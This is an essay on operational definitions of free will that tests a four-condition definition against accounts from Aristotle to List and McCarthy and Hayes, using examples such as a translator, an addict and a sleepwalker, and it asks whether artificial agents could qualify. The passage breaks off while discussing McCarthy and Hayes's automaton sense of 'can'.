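# Operational definitions of free will: choosing while aware of oneself as the chooser, in people and artificial agents

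## What an operational definition of free will must do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes "free will" as the standard name for a significant kind of control over one's actions. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is and whether anyone has it. Some definitions name things that an observer could check. One of them, the candidate definition, has four conditions, which an ordinary choice can illustrate.

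A publisher offers a freelance translator a fixed monthly fee for a year, provided that she takes no other clients. She can sign the contract or send it back unsigned, so she has *options*, meaning two or more actions open to her. "Open" could mean possible given her bank balance or possible given the entire history of the universe, and anyone designing a test has to state which sense they are using.

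She considers that signing would bring a steady income but lose her two clients she likes, while declining would let her keep those clients, who pay late. This is *comparison of consequences*, which means working out what each option would lead to and ranking the results before acting. Someone who signs without reading has the same options but skips this step.

She signs because of the ranking. If she had heard that the publisher was close to bankruptcy, or had cared more about variety than money, she would not have signed. *Control* means that the agent's goals and beliefs cause the action, and that the action would have been different if they had been different. A muscle spasm might drag her pen across the same line, but it would have happened whatever she thought of the publisher.

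She also knows that the outcome depends on her decision. *Awareness of oneself as the chooser* requires the agent to represent both that a decision will settle which option happens and that the decision is its own. A driver deep in conversation who steers around a pothole may meet the other conditions, roughly and quickly, without representing that there was a decision to make.

This combination can't be attributed to a single author. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends a three-part checklist that includes options and control. The computer scientist McCarthy (2000) distinguished having choices from being conscious of them.

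### Agents, determinism and consciousness

An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals, based on how it takes the world to be, so the translator is an agent but a river is not. Computer scientists use the word more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces part of the confusion to the many recent products called agents because they contain a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

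A language-model agent combines a language model with memory, tools and a loop that lets it act over many steps. The main example in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is the agents that Park and colleagues built for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent observes, reflects, and uses the model to form a plan from its beliefs and desires. People disagree about whether "belief" and "desire" are the right words for what such an agent stores.

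Being an agent is also not enough for having free will. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes to assess agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A system could presumably score high on all three without ever representing an alternative to what it is doing.

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the state of the world a century before the translator's birth fixed that she would sign.

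Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Hobbes and other early defenders argued that the opposite of freedom is external constraint. On this view, the translator signs freely if she wants to sign and nothing external prevents her. List cites a recent survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) holds that people have free will and that free will is impossible in a deterministic world. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century defender, required that the person herself cause the choice, not merely that her desires cause it.

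Sceptics about free will think people never have it. List describes sceptics who think the translator has no more control over the signature than over a reflex, because both come from a physical system following the laws of nature.

All of these camps could agree that she meets the four conditions, on some reading of "open". The libertarian would add that signing and declining must both have been possible given the whole of the past. The sceptic would grant that she compares her options and controls what she does, but would refuse to call this free will. Testing for the four conditions cannot settle this disagreement, but it can show which systems have the capacities the camps disagree about. Adding randomness does not make a choice free either. Lavazza (2016) observes in *Free Will and Neuroscience* that if a man rolls a die to decide whom to marry, the choice is not free, because nothing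 about the bride accounts for it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the point to language models, which usually pick each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, and writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

The word "conscious" also needs to be split into two senses. Access consciousness means that information is available to a system for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. The exclusivity clause is conscious in this sense if the translator can take it into account, complain about it to a friend and try to have it struck out. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. The translator's unease as she signs is an example.

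Awareness of oneself as the chooser requires a representation that the agent can use, so it is a form of access consciousness. List likewise treats felt experience as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since many philosophers find it coherent to imagine a being that does everything a person does and feels nothing. Felt experience also does not guarantee the representation. Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, note that a person can be consciously aware of a decision that she makes by intuition, without reflecting on herself or her needs.

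Some authors define consciousness functionally. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines it as the ability to assess and reason about one's own state alongside that of the environment and to list possible alternatives. A machine could meet that definition, and whether it has felt experience would still be an open question.

### What a test can show

An operational definition states what someone must observe or test for a term to apply. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, so he had to create new measures of pressure. He came to distrust concepts that had no method of measurement, and in 1927 he went so far as to claim that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

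Psychologists took this up enthusiastically. Edward Tolman defined hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, writes that the stock example in methodology courses is anger, which students learn to measure by loudness of voice or blood pressure.

The anger example also shows the problem with the drastic version. If "anger" means only loudness, a calm woman shouting across a busy road is angry, and nobody can object that the measure is wrong. A measure can only be valid or invalid if the concept means something beyond the measure. Bridgman later conceded that his formula went too far when taken out of context. The philosopher Uljana Feest finds a milder reading in the better psychologists of the period, and it survives the objection. On this reading, an operational definition specifies, provisionally, which observations researchers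 will accept as signs of the thing they are studying.

List uses his driving licence to illustrate the difference between an *indicator* and a *defining criterion*. The licence indicates that he can drive, but the ability itself consists in what he can do with a car. One can add that this indicator can be wrong in both directions, since some people drive well without a licence and some licence-holders have not driven in thirty years. Its reliability also depends on how people get licences. Where officials sell them, holding one shows very little about a person's ability to drive.

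Language models learned from text by people who make choices and write about making them, so a model might produce the sentence "I weighed both offers and chose the first" whether or not it had weighed them. A test that relied on such sentences alone could not establish that it had.

The law sometimes deliberately defines an ability by a test. Under *Persons who lack capacity*, the opening part of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another and of not deciding. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, and the person can communicate by any means. This is close to a working test of whether someone can compare consequences. It does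 not require the person to recognize the decision as his own, and it does not mention determinism.

Lavazza proposes a "free will index" based on standard psychological tests of self-control and mental flexibility, such as the Stroop test (naming the colour of the ink when the printed word names another colour). He would score each test from 0 to 4, adjusting for age and education, and combine the scores. He presents the index as a first step and admits that it measures potential capacities in a laboratory and leaves out whatever restricts a person's freedom in a particular situation; so the translator could score 4 on every test even if she signed with a gun at her head.

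### Four standards

An operational definition of free will has to classify the clear human cases correctly. It should count a competent adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances as free, but not a sleepwalker or someone who acts from compulsion or while intoxicated. These cases are List's, and they are deliberately easy, since a definition that gets them wrong probably describes something other than free will.

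Some respectable ideas do badly on these requirements. One is that a free choice must be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in any restaurant, but he still chooses it. Lau and Hiemisch's model has a related difficulty if it is read as a yes-or-no definition. They rate a decision as freer when its options are closely matched, so taking a good apple over a rotten one has little freedom in its structure, though the person surely takes it freely in the everyday sense. This doesn't refute Lau and Hiemisch, because they intend a scale and deliberately avoid the term "free will".

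The definition must also be one that a system can fail. List attributes free will only where treating the system as a choice-maker explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical account does. A thermostat fails this test, even though one can describe it as "believing" that the room is too cold and "choosing" to switch on the heating. If such a description were enough, almost anything with a feedback loop would have free will, and the term would not help to tell systems apart.

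The definition also cannot require a particular material. If it required neurons, every machine would fail without being tested, and the result would tell us nothing about what machines can do. List quotes Daniel Dennett's reminder that people are made of cells, each a mindless mechanism, so having mindless parts cannot be the reason to deny machines free will.

Evidence about mechanism is still admissible. Keshet argues from the way language models generate text that they lack "intrinsic intentionality", meaning states that are about something for the system itself and not merely for the people who interpret it. This argument does not break the rule about materials, because Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. However, he explains the notion by contrasting cases. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, whereas a thermometer with a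 wrong reading merely malfunctions. The contrast is clear for people and thermometers, but it does not supply the procedure that an operational definition needs for classifying systems in between.

Finally, the definition must not require powers that no human has. List mentions a proposal by Blum and Blum to define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which would rule out the translator as well as the thermostat. A judge hearing a case about her contract would not ask whether she could have broken the laws of nature, or whether she controlled everything that formed her character. Constant conscious supervision is a less obvious example of an impossible requirement. People do a great deal out of trained habit, which is why Lavazza ties free will to skills that a person can use without moment-by-moment conscious control.

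A sceptic will object that this standard decides the result in advance, since the sceptic thinks free will requires something impossible and so nobody has it. The objection is fair up to a point, because the standard is a decision to look for a difference between the translator and the sleepwalker. The sceptic can also accept that difference, under another name.

Can an artificial agent meet all four conditions, and what evidence would show that it does? If it did, would it have free will in the ordinary sense of the term, or something new called by the same name?

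Bridgman's work on length shows why the answer to the second question is not obvious. We can measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, but measuring the distance to a star requires quite different operations. He thought it safe to use one word for both only where the methods overlap and agree, and warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". Lavazza similarly acknowledges that his index may not match the intuitive concept of free will. In *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being*, 64% of the participants mentioned making decisions or choices when they explained the term, and none of them relied on indeterminism. This gives some support to a definition based on choice, but the participants were explaining what free will means, and they might still be unwilling to apply the term to a machine.

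## Philosophical accounts behind the definition

Philosophers connected freedom with choosing long before the first surveys on the subject. All four conditions in the candidate definition have some precedent in their work, but some accounts omit one of these conditions, and several add one that the definition lacks.

Two examples help to compare these accounts. In the first, a man addicted to heroin hates his addiction, has decided to stop and has told his sister so, but tonight he injects anyway. In the second, a sleepwalker unlocks her front door and moves her neighbour's parcel out into the rain. Most of us would hesitate to say that either of them acted freely, but probably for different reasons.

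### Deliberation, and knowing who is acting

The idea of comparing consequences goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle wanted to know when people deserve praise, blame or pardon, which he thought legislators needed to know too. He was not writing about free will as such. *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nichomachean Ethics iii 1-5* (Bobzien, 2014) concentrates on his theory of what makes us responsible for our actions and character.

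For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, because he contributes nothing to where he goes. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does something nobody would do for its own sake, but he does it to save his crew, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary than to involuntary. By that reasoning, the translator who signs at gunpoint also acts more or less voluntarily, so an act can be voluntary in Aristotle's sense without being free in the everyday sense.

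Aristotle treats choice as narrower than voluntary action. Children, animals and adults acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily, but they do not choose, because choice follows deliberation. A doctor, for example, takes healing as his goal and deliberates about how to achieve it. If several things would produce health, he looks for the one that would do so most easily and best, then asks how to bring that about. He works backwards in this way until he reaches something he can do himself, which is what he chooses. If he meets an impossibility, such as needing money he cannot get, he gives up. Aristotle therefore defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

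That phrase contains three of the four conditions. Aristotle says that whoever is free to do something is also free to refrain from it, so the agent has options. The agent deliberates by comparing consequences, but only those of different means to an end the agent takes as settled. The agent has control because the desire follows the deliberation.

He also comes close to the fourth condition. His list of things a person can be ignorant of includes who is acting, what the act is, whom it affects, what instrument the agent is using and what the act will lead to. But he rules out ignorance of who is acting, "for how could he not know himself?" He adds that people stop asking how to act once they have traced the origin of the action back to themselves, and to the ruling part of themselves, which does the choosing. He thinks any sane person has this self-knowledge, which may be a safe assumption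 about people, so he sees no need to test for it.

The sleepwalker's movements originate in her, but her act is not voluntary because she does not know what she is doing or whose parcel she is carrying. Aristotle calls such an act involuntary if she regrets it when she finds out, and merely "not voluntary" if she does not.

The addict resembles Aristotle's incontinent man, who acts from appetite and not from choice. He injects voluntarily, but his desire has not followed his deliberation. Aristotle would probably still blame him for the earlier choices that led to his addiction. A man who has thrown a stone cannot call it back, but it was in his power not to throw it, and the same is true of someone who has ruined his health by ignoring his doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the earlier choices came from the character the man had then, so this reply only raises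 the question of whether he could have chosen differently at that time.

### Doing what one wants

Early modern compatibilists required much less. Hobbes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, defined liberty as the absence of impediments to action other than those "contained in the nature and intrinsical quality of the agent". By this definition, a locked door takes away a person's liberty to leave the house, but an intense fear of open spaces presumably does not.

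Hobbes, Locke and Hume also agreed that "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had preferred or willed to." In this sense, the translator could have declined the contract because she would have declined it if she had preferred to. Several writers in this tradition add that a person determines her own action when her strongest desires cause it.

This account is almost the same as the control condition of the candidate definition. It also makes having options a matter of control, since an option is open if wanting to take it would lead the agent to do so. It doesn't require comparison or self-awareness, so acting on a sufficiently strong impulse is enough.

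On this account, the addict is as free as the translator, because nothing outside him stands in his way, heroin is what he most strongly desires, and he would have abstained if he had desired that more. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, says the familiar account confuses free action with intentional action. Anyone who does something intentionally was able to do it, so if freedom is only the ability to do what one wants, no intentional act can be unfree. He quotes Isaiah Berlin's challenge to determinists to explain why it would be reasonable to hold ordinary people responsible but not kleptomaniacs. Watson thinks compatibilism can survive this challenge, though not in the crude form he finds in its defenders "from Hobbes to J. J. C. Smart".

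The sleepwalker is harder to classify. If no desire causes her movements, she lacks control. But a sleepwalker who heads for the fridge seems to want something. If hunger moves her and nobody stops her, the account cannot exclude her, because it does not require her to know what she is doing.

Critics such as Reid and Kant said that free will requires more than being able to act differently if one willed differently. The person must also have been able to will differently. Locke thought this absurd, because asking whether a man can will what he wills supposes one will that determines another, a further will that determines that one, and so on without end. Locke has a point about the regress, but an addict can complain without absurdity that he wants heroin and wants not to want it.

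### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt built a theory on that complaint. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves him to act, or would move him if he acted.

Some second-order desires are only desires to feel a desire, not to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The physician doesn't want to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he couldn't. When someone wants a particular desire to be his will, meaning the desire that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, and he thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

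Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a *wanton*. He includes all non-human animals, young children and some adults in this class. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but when his desires conflict, he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt would therefore deny free will even to a wanton who has options, compares their consequences and acts on the comparison.

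Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain but takes the drug anyway, so he can say that the force moving him to take it is not his own. The wanton addict never considers which desire he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition.

For Frankfurt, free will consists in making one's will agree with one's second-order volitions. Neither the unwilling addict nor the wanton does this. The willing addict's will is not free either, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt says that the addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. This fits Frankfurt's earlier argument in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) that a person can be responsible without having been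 able to do otherwise. Greenspan treats the two positions as complementary.

Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that the pair is useful because both men lack control over what they do but differ in whether the action expresses the self. Anyone who excuses both is therefore judging by control, while anyone who excuses only the unwilling addict is judging by self-expression. The candidate definition requires control. The willing addict would have injected even if his considered goals had been different, so he does not meet it, provided that the craving does not count as one of those goals.

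The sleepwalker has second-order volitions during the day, but none is active when she picks up the parcel. *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the idea of a wanton to single acts, so that a person acts wantonly when the desire that moves her does not result from a second-order volition. This describes the sleepwalker well enough. Even if she happened to do in her sleep exactly what she would want to be moved to do, this would be a coincidence she had not brought about, and Frankfurt does not count that as freedom.

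Having this hierarchy of desires does not guarantee awareness of oneself as the chooser. Frankfurt allows that people can be unaware of their desires or mistaken about them, and he says in a footnote that this applies to second-order desires too. A person could therefore have a second-order desire without being able to report it or reason from it.

Morton (1989), in *Why there is no concept of a person*, objects that Frankfurt's concept of a person ignored the indexical "I". This omission might matter. For example, a woman in a drug trial could read an anonymous file about patient 14 and hope that patient 14 will overcome the craving, without knowing that she is patient 14. She would have a desire about her own desire but be far from recognizing a decision as hers.

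### Watson's objection

Watson objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Suppose the addict wants not to want heroin only because he has absorbed his sister's disapproval, and he wishes he could stop caring what she thinks. He now has a third-order desire, and it is not obvious which of the three is truly his own.

Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* quotes Watson asking "what prevents wantonness with regard to one's higher-order volitions". Frankfurt had answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making a "decisive commitment" to one of his desires. Watson calls this answer arbitrary if it means only that the series must stop. Frankfurt later admitted that the notion was "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's later revisions stop the regress but do not give sufficient grounds for human personhood.

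Watson focuses on where a desire comes from. He distinguishes *valuing* something, which means judging it good, from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while placing no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson explains the difference with decision theory, in which an agent scores each action by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

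$$D(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, V(s)$$

Here *D(a)* is the expected desirability of action *a*, *P(s | a)* is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent does *a*, and *V(s)* is the value of that outcome. Suppose the addict values keeping his job at 10 and the drug at 0. He thinks he has a 60% chance of keeping the job if he abstains tonight and a 10% chance if he injects. Abstaining scores 6 and injecting scores 1. If he valued the drug at 20, injecting would score 21 and abstaining would still score 6.

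Hume held that reason makes this calculation but does not set the values that go into it, while Plato held, and Watson broadly accepts, that reason also sets the values. The addict who puts no value on the drug reaches the right answer by his own standards when he compares the consequences, but he injects anyway. His own motivation has stopped him from doing what he most values, which is what Watson means by an unfree action. The comparison does not cover the sleepwalker, because Watson's problem concerns intentional acts, and what she does with the parcel is presumably not intentional under any description that involves her values.

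Watson concedes in a footnote that his distinction does not separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. A man who takes a third slice of cake against his better judgment also wants something more strongly than he values it. If that were enough to make an act unfree, much everyday behaviour would be too.

### Responding to reasons

The cake-eater and the addict may differ in what it would take to stop them. The cake-eater would stop eating if someone told him that the cake contained nuts and he was allergic to them. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of *reasons-responsiveness* starts from differences of this kind. Delarivière's *Artificial Free Will* presents it as a theory about how an agent takes in reasons and whether they affect what the agent does.

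*Receptivity* is the ability to recognize reasons for acting one way or another. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to be regular and to form a pattern that others can understand, but they require only weak reactivity. This means roughly that in at least one possible situation the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

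Delarivière illustrates the pattern with a dancer called Matilda. She need not stop dancing for every good reason, perhaps not even for €100. But if she would stop for exactly €92.35 and no other sum, her responses would not form a sane pattern, and we would doubt that she was responding to the money as a reason.

The sleepwalker fails because she lacks receptivity. A note on the parcel saying "please leave this here" would not affect her. The addict is a harder case. He knows the reasons for abstaining well, so his responsibility depends on reactivity, which is a weak requirement. If he would put the syringe away with a policeman in the room, he seems to be reactive enough to count as responsible.

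Fischer and Ravizza can reply that their test applies to the mechanism that actually produced the action. The policeman might trigger a different process in the addict, one that plays no part in how he acts when he is alone. But this reply requires saying where one mechanism ends and another begins, which is hard to do without already having a view about whether the addict is free. Requiring more reactivity would exclude the addict more firmly, but it might also exclude the cake-eater.

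Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the agent could actually have done otherwise. They consider what the mechanism would do in other situations to determine what sort of mechanism it is. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which in their full theory involves the agent's coming to see himself as the source of his behaviour. This view of oneself is closer to the fourth condition of the candidate definition than anything in Hobbes or Watson.

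Dennett asked which kinds of free will are "worth wanting". According to List, Dennett sees free will as an evolved capacity that lets humans deal flexibly with complicated surroundings. Delarivière quotes Dennett's description of a more demanding kind of agent, a deliberator, which can have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. A deliberator can also examine and change the settings that govern how it searches for and evaluates options.

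This suggests a way round Watson's regress. Delarivière, who draws heavily on Dennett, considers someone who would like to control his appetite for pizza because it is damaging his health, and who would also like to control his dieting if that became unhealthy. People don't need an endless series of such controls, only enough control to get what is of value to them, and addiction is bad because it makes them insensitive to that. On this approach, the addict's reflection doesn't give him enough control when the craving comes, and failures of this kind come in degrees, whereas the sleepwalker isn't deliberating at all.

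Dennett was less consistent about whether free will requires options. In some writings, he held that it doesn't. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, and Dennett thought that Luther acted freely even though he could not have done otherwise. Elsewhere, Dennett defended a sense in which people have options even if determinism is true.

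### List's checklist

List disagrees with Dennett about Luther. Luther could have recanted, he thinks, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. He had a genuine choice and strongly preferred one side of it. So List keeps alternatives in his definition of free will, which has three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the bearer of free will can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
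- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control*: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a *difference-making cause* of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not raise it if he did not intend to vote "yes", and he would still raise it with that intention if the meeting were slightly different. His intentions do not make this kind of difference to his digestion.

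He assumes that an agent has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions, "perhaps with some fine-tuning". He supports this by citing the distinctions that courts draw and the way everyday psychology and the social sciences explain behaviour as choice. These practices show that the three conditions matter for free will, but not that it requires nothing else.

The list includes comparing consequences only indirectly. List says that when we explain behaviour by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent "somehow considers or evaluates" its options, but he allows the evaluation to be fast and instinctive. A tennis player choosing between a lob and a drive would count as evaluating them even without working out where either would lead.

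List's checklist does not require the agent to be aware of itself as the chooser, and he says that there could be free will without any experience of free will. McCarthy's distinction between having choices and being conscious of them is a closer precedent for the fourth condition, and so is Kant's view that anyone who deliberates has to think of herself as free.

List says that sleepwalkers and people acting from compulsion fail his test, but he does not say which conditions they fail. This hardly matters for the sleepwalker, because she has no intention about the parcel that could make a difference. It matters a good deal for the addict, because he has causal control by the two-part test. If he had not intended to inject, he would not have done so, and on a similar evening the same intention would lead to the same act.

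To exclude the addict, List could say that abstaining was not a real alternative for him. List reads "alternative" at the level of the agent's psychology, not its physics, so the claim would be that a man in this psychological state cannot abstain. That may be true of some addicts. Or List could do some of the fine-tuning he mentions and require that the right intentional states make the difference. He would then have to say something about cravings and values after all.

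### A thin definition or a rich one

The table compares the accounts on the four conditions of the candidate definition. "Optional" means an account allows the condition but does not require it in every case.

| Account | Options | Comparison of consequences | Control | Awareness of oneself as the chooser | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, on choice | Required | Required, for means only | Required | Partly required: the agent knows who is acting | Knowledge of the circumstances |
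| Hobbes and Hume | Required, as "would have, if she had wanted to" | Absent | Required | Absent | No external obstacle |
| Frankfurt | Required for a free will, absent for acting freely | Optional | Required | Optional | Second-order volitions |
| Watson | Optional | Required, as a ranking by value | Required | Absent | Values distinct from desires |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Absent | Optional | Required | Partly required: the agent sees himself as the source | Receptivity to reasons |
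| Dennett | Optional | Required | Required | Optional | Flexibility |
| List | Required | Optional | Required | Absent | Nothing |
| Candidate definition | Required | Required | Required | Required | Nothing |

Every account requires control, though they disagree about what has to be doing the controlling. Awareness has the least support in the table.

List prefers what he calls "thin" definitions, which build in few assumptions. If free will included consciousness by definition, proof that a system was not conscious would show that it was not free, regardless of how it chooses. He keeps moral responsibility separate for the same reason. He thinks great apes plausibly have all three of his capacities, although they largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. He also thinks companies and other organized groups arguably meet his conditions. A critic could take the inclusion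 of companies as a sign that the definition is too thin.

A thin definition also fits how people usually act. It would be strange to say that a driver who avoids a pothole while talking steers unfreely. A defender of the fourth condition would probably have to require only that the agent *can* represent the decision, as the driver could if a passenger asked why he swerved.

The argument for a richer definition is that a thin one can miss important differences between agents. Frankfurt's wanton, for example, might well pass List's checklist. Delarivière gives a practical reason to care about such differences. Where it works, explaining to an agent why it should not do something takes the least effort of any way to change its behavior, but it works only if the agent can apply the explanation to its own conduct. A dog and the translator may both have options and control, but only the translator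 can make use of being told that the decision is hers.

"Rich" covers two different additions. Frankfurt and Watson add a requirement about which desires move the agent, while the candidate definition adds one about what the agent knows. Suppose someone injects a drug every evening against his own judgment, believing each time that the decision is his. He fully meets the awareness condition, but his self-knowledge does not make him free.

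Only the control condition can exclude the addict from the candidate definition. For it to do so, "goals" must mean the goals by which the agent ranked the options, not whatever urge the agent acts on. The addict then fails the condition because he ranked abstaining first and his ranking made no difference to what he did. The cake-eater also fails, at least on this occasion, so the definition shares Watson's difficulty about weakness of will. Testing how reliably an agent's rankings govern its actions, instead of whether they did so once, could soften this result.

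The sleepwalker case doesn't independently support the awareness condition either. She lacks that awareness, but she also hasn't compared any options, and her values don't explain where the parcel ended up. The argument for the condition must rest on what such awareness enables an agent to do. Anyone who finds that argument unconvincing can still use tests of the other three conditions if the testers report a separate result for each condition, since readers can't recover those results from a single verdict of "free" or "not free".

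## Testing whether an agent has options

A chess program that uses no random numbers always plays the same move from the same position and internal state. Suppose it moves a knight. It would never have moved the bishop in that state, but the rules allowed a bishop move, so it seems natural to say that it could have. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, treated this as a practical problem for programmers. They wanted a program to decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different actions it can do, which requires a sense of "can" that covers actions it will not take, "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

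There are three main ways to say that a deterministic agent could have done something else. A tester can ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, what its outputs could have achieved, or what a coarser description of it still allows. These questions can have different answers for the same agent, so testers have to say which one they are asking.

### If it had chosen to

Hobbes and Hume took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) calls this the conditional interpretation and also finds it in the twentieth-century philosophers G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer. This interpretation is compatible with determinism because it concerns what would happen if circumstances were different. It is also easy to test on a program by overwriting the stored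 choice and checking whether the rest of the program carries out the new one.

The standard objection to the conditional reading concerns agents who could not have chosen differently. A man might fear open spaces so intensely that he cannot even try to leave his house. The door is unlocked and his legs work, so he would succeed if he tried. On the conditional reading he can leave, but most of us would say that he can't. The same problem arises with programs. A ticket machine might contain a working refund routine and a line of code that always selects "no refund". If a tester overwrites that selection, the machine issues a refund, so it passes the test for an option it never selects in normal use.

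List adapts an argument from Keith Lehrer to show that the problem does not depend on intuitions about phobias. Suppose that the man does not try to leave, and that if he does not try, he cannot leave. It follows that he cannot leave. But it could still be true that he would leave if he tried, so "he can leave" and "he would leave if he tried" cannot mean the same thing. One could add that he must also have been able to try, but then "able" would still need explaining.

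A more recent version replaces the conditional with a disposition, a general tendency to succeed when one tries in suitable circumstances. List's counterexample is a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the disposition, even though she can't play at that moment. The same problem can arise when testing artificial agents, because a good record across many runs shows what a system can generally do but may not show what it could have done in one particular run.

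### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a set of connected automata. Each automaton sends signals that depend on its state, and its present state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one automaton can do, we imagine disconnecting its output lines and feeding signals into them from outside. The automaton *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those lines would bring it about, whether or not the automaton would actually have sent that sequence.

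Their example has three automata, whose states and signals are whole numbers from 0 upwards. Automaton 2 receives signals from the other two and changes state by this rule:

$$a_2(t+1) = a_2(t) + s_1(t) + 2\,s_3(t)$$

Here *a₂(t)* is the state of automaton 2 at time *t*, and *s₁(t)* and *s₃(t)* are the signals from automata 1 and 3. Automaton 1's state goes up by 1 at each step. It sends 2 when its state is 0 and sends 1 otherwise. Automaton 3 sends 0 when its state is 0 and sends 1 otherwise. If it starts in state 0, it stays there.

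All three automata start in state 0. At time 0, automaton 1 sends 2 and automaton 3 sends 0, so automaton 2 moves to state 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. After that, automaton 1 sends 1 at every step, which moves automaton 2 to state 3, then state 4, and so on. Automaton 2 has skipped state 1 and can never reach it, because no signal is negative.

Automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1. To test this, we cut automaton 1's output line and send 1 in its place at time 0, which puts automaton 2 in state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Automaton 1 won't do this, because it is in state 0 at time 0 and sends 2 in that state.

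Now we reconnect automaton 1 and cut the line from automaton 3. If we send any signal *x* at time 0, automaton 2 moves to 0 + 2 + 2*x*, which is at least 2, so automaton 3 cannot put automaton 2 in state 1. (McCarthy repeats the example in 2000 and mistakenly gives 1 as the state automaton 2 reaches here, but the equations give 2.) Automaton 3 could, however, take automaton 2 straight to state 4 by sending 1 at time 0, which is another thing it can do but won't.

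So automata 1 and 3 differ, even though neither ever puts automaton 2 in state 1 and the whole system is deterministic. We worked this out with complete knowledge of the system, so the difference does not depend on anyone's ignorance. McCarthy and Hayes think a program that decides by reasoning should use this sense of "can". Until it has finished reasoning, it has not computed what it will do, so it makes sense for it to consider everything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) accordingly separates the mechanism that generates the choices, which uses a non-determinist theory as a computational device, from the deterministic mechanism that chooses among them. This sense of "can" also helps a program learn from its mistakes, because it can work out that a different output would have succeeded and change its procedures.

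If the system also receives signals from outside, "can" has two possible meanings. In the stricter sense, a controller can keep a room at 20 degrees in unknown weather only if one fixed schedule of switching the heating on and off would work in every weather. No such schedule exists, so the controller cannot do it. In the looser sense it can, because some controller in the same place could do it by responding to a thermometer. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which meaning was preferable, and McCarthy later expected both to be useful.

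In either version, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. A controller jammed in the "off" position has the same options as a working one. This seems wrong if we want to know about the controller, but it fits some of what people mean by freedom. McCarthy remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices in this sense, though not the sort of free will that some hope to find in quantum mechanics.

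### Where to cut

McCarthy and Hayes make the result less strange by dividing a person into several automata and moving the cut inwards. If we cut at the joints and supply any motions we like, the person can run at top speed for an hour and jump over a building. If we cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, his muscles limit him and he can no longer do either. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned how, because some pattern of nerve impulses would keep him upright.

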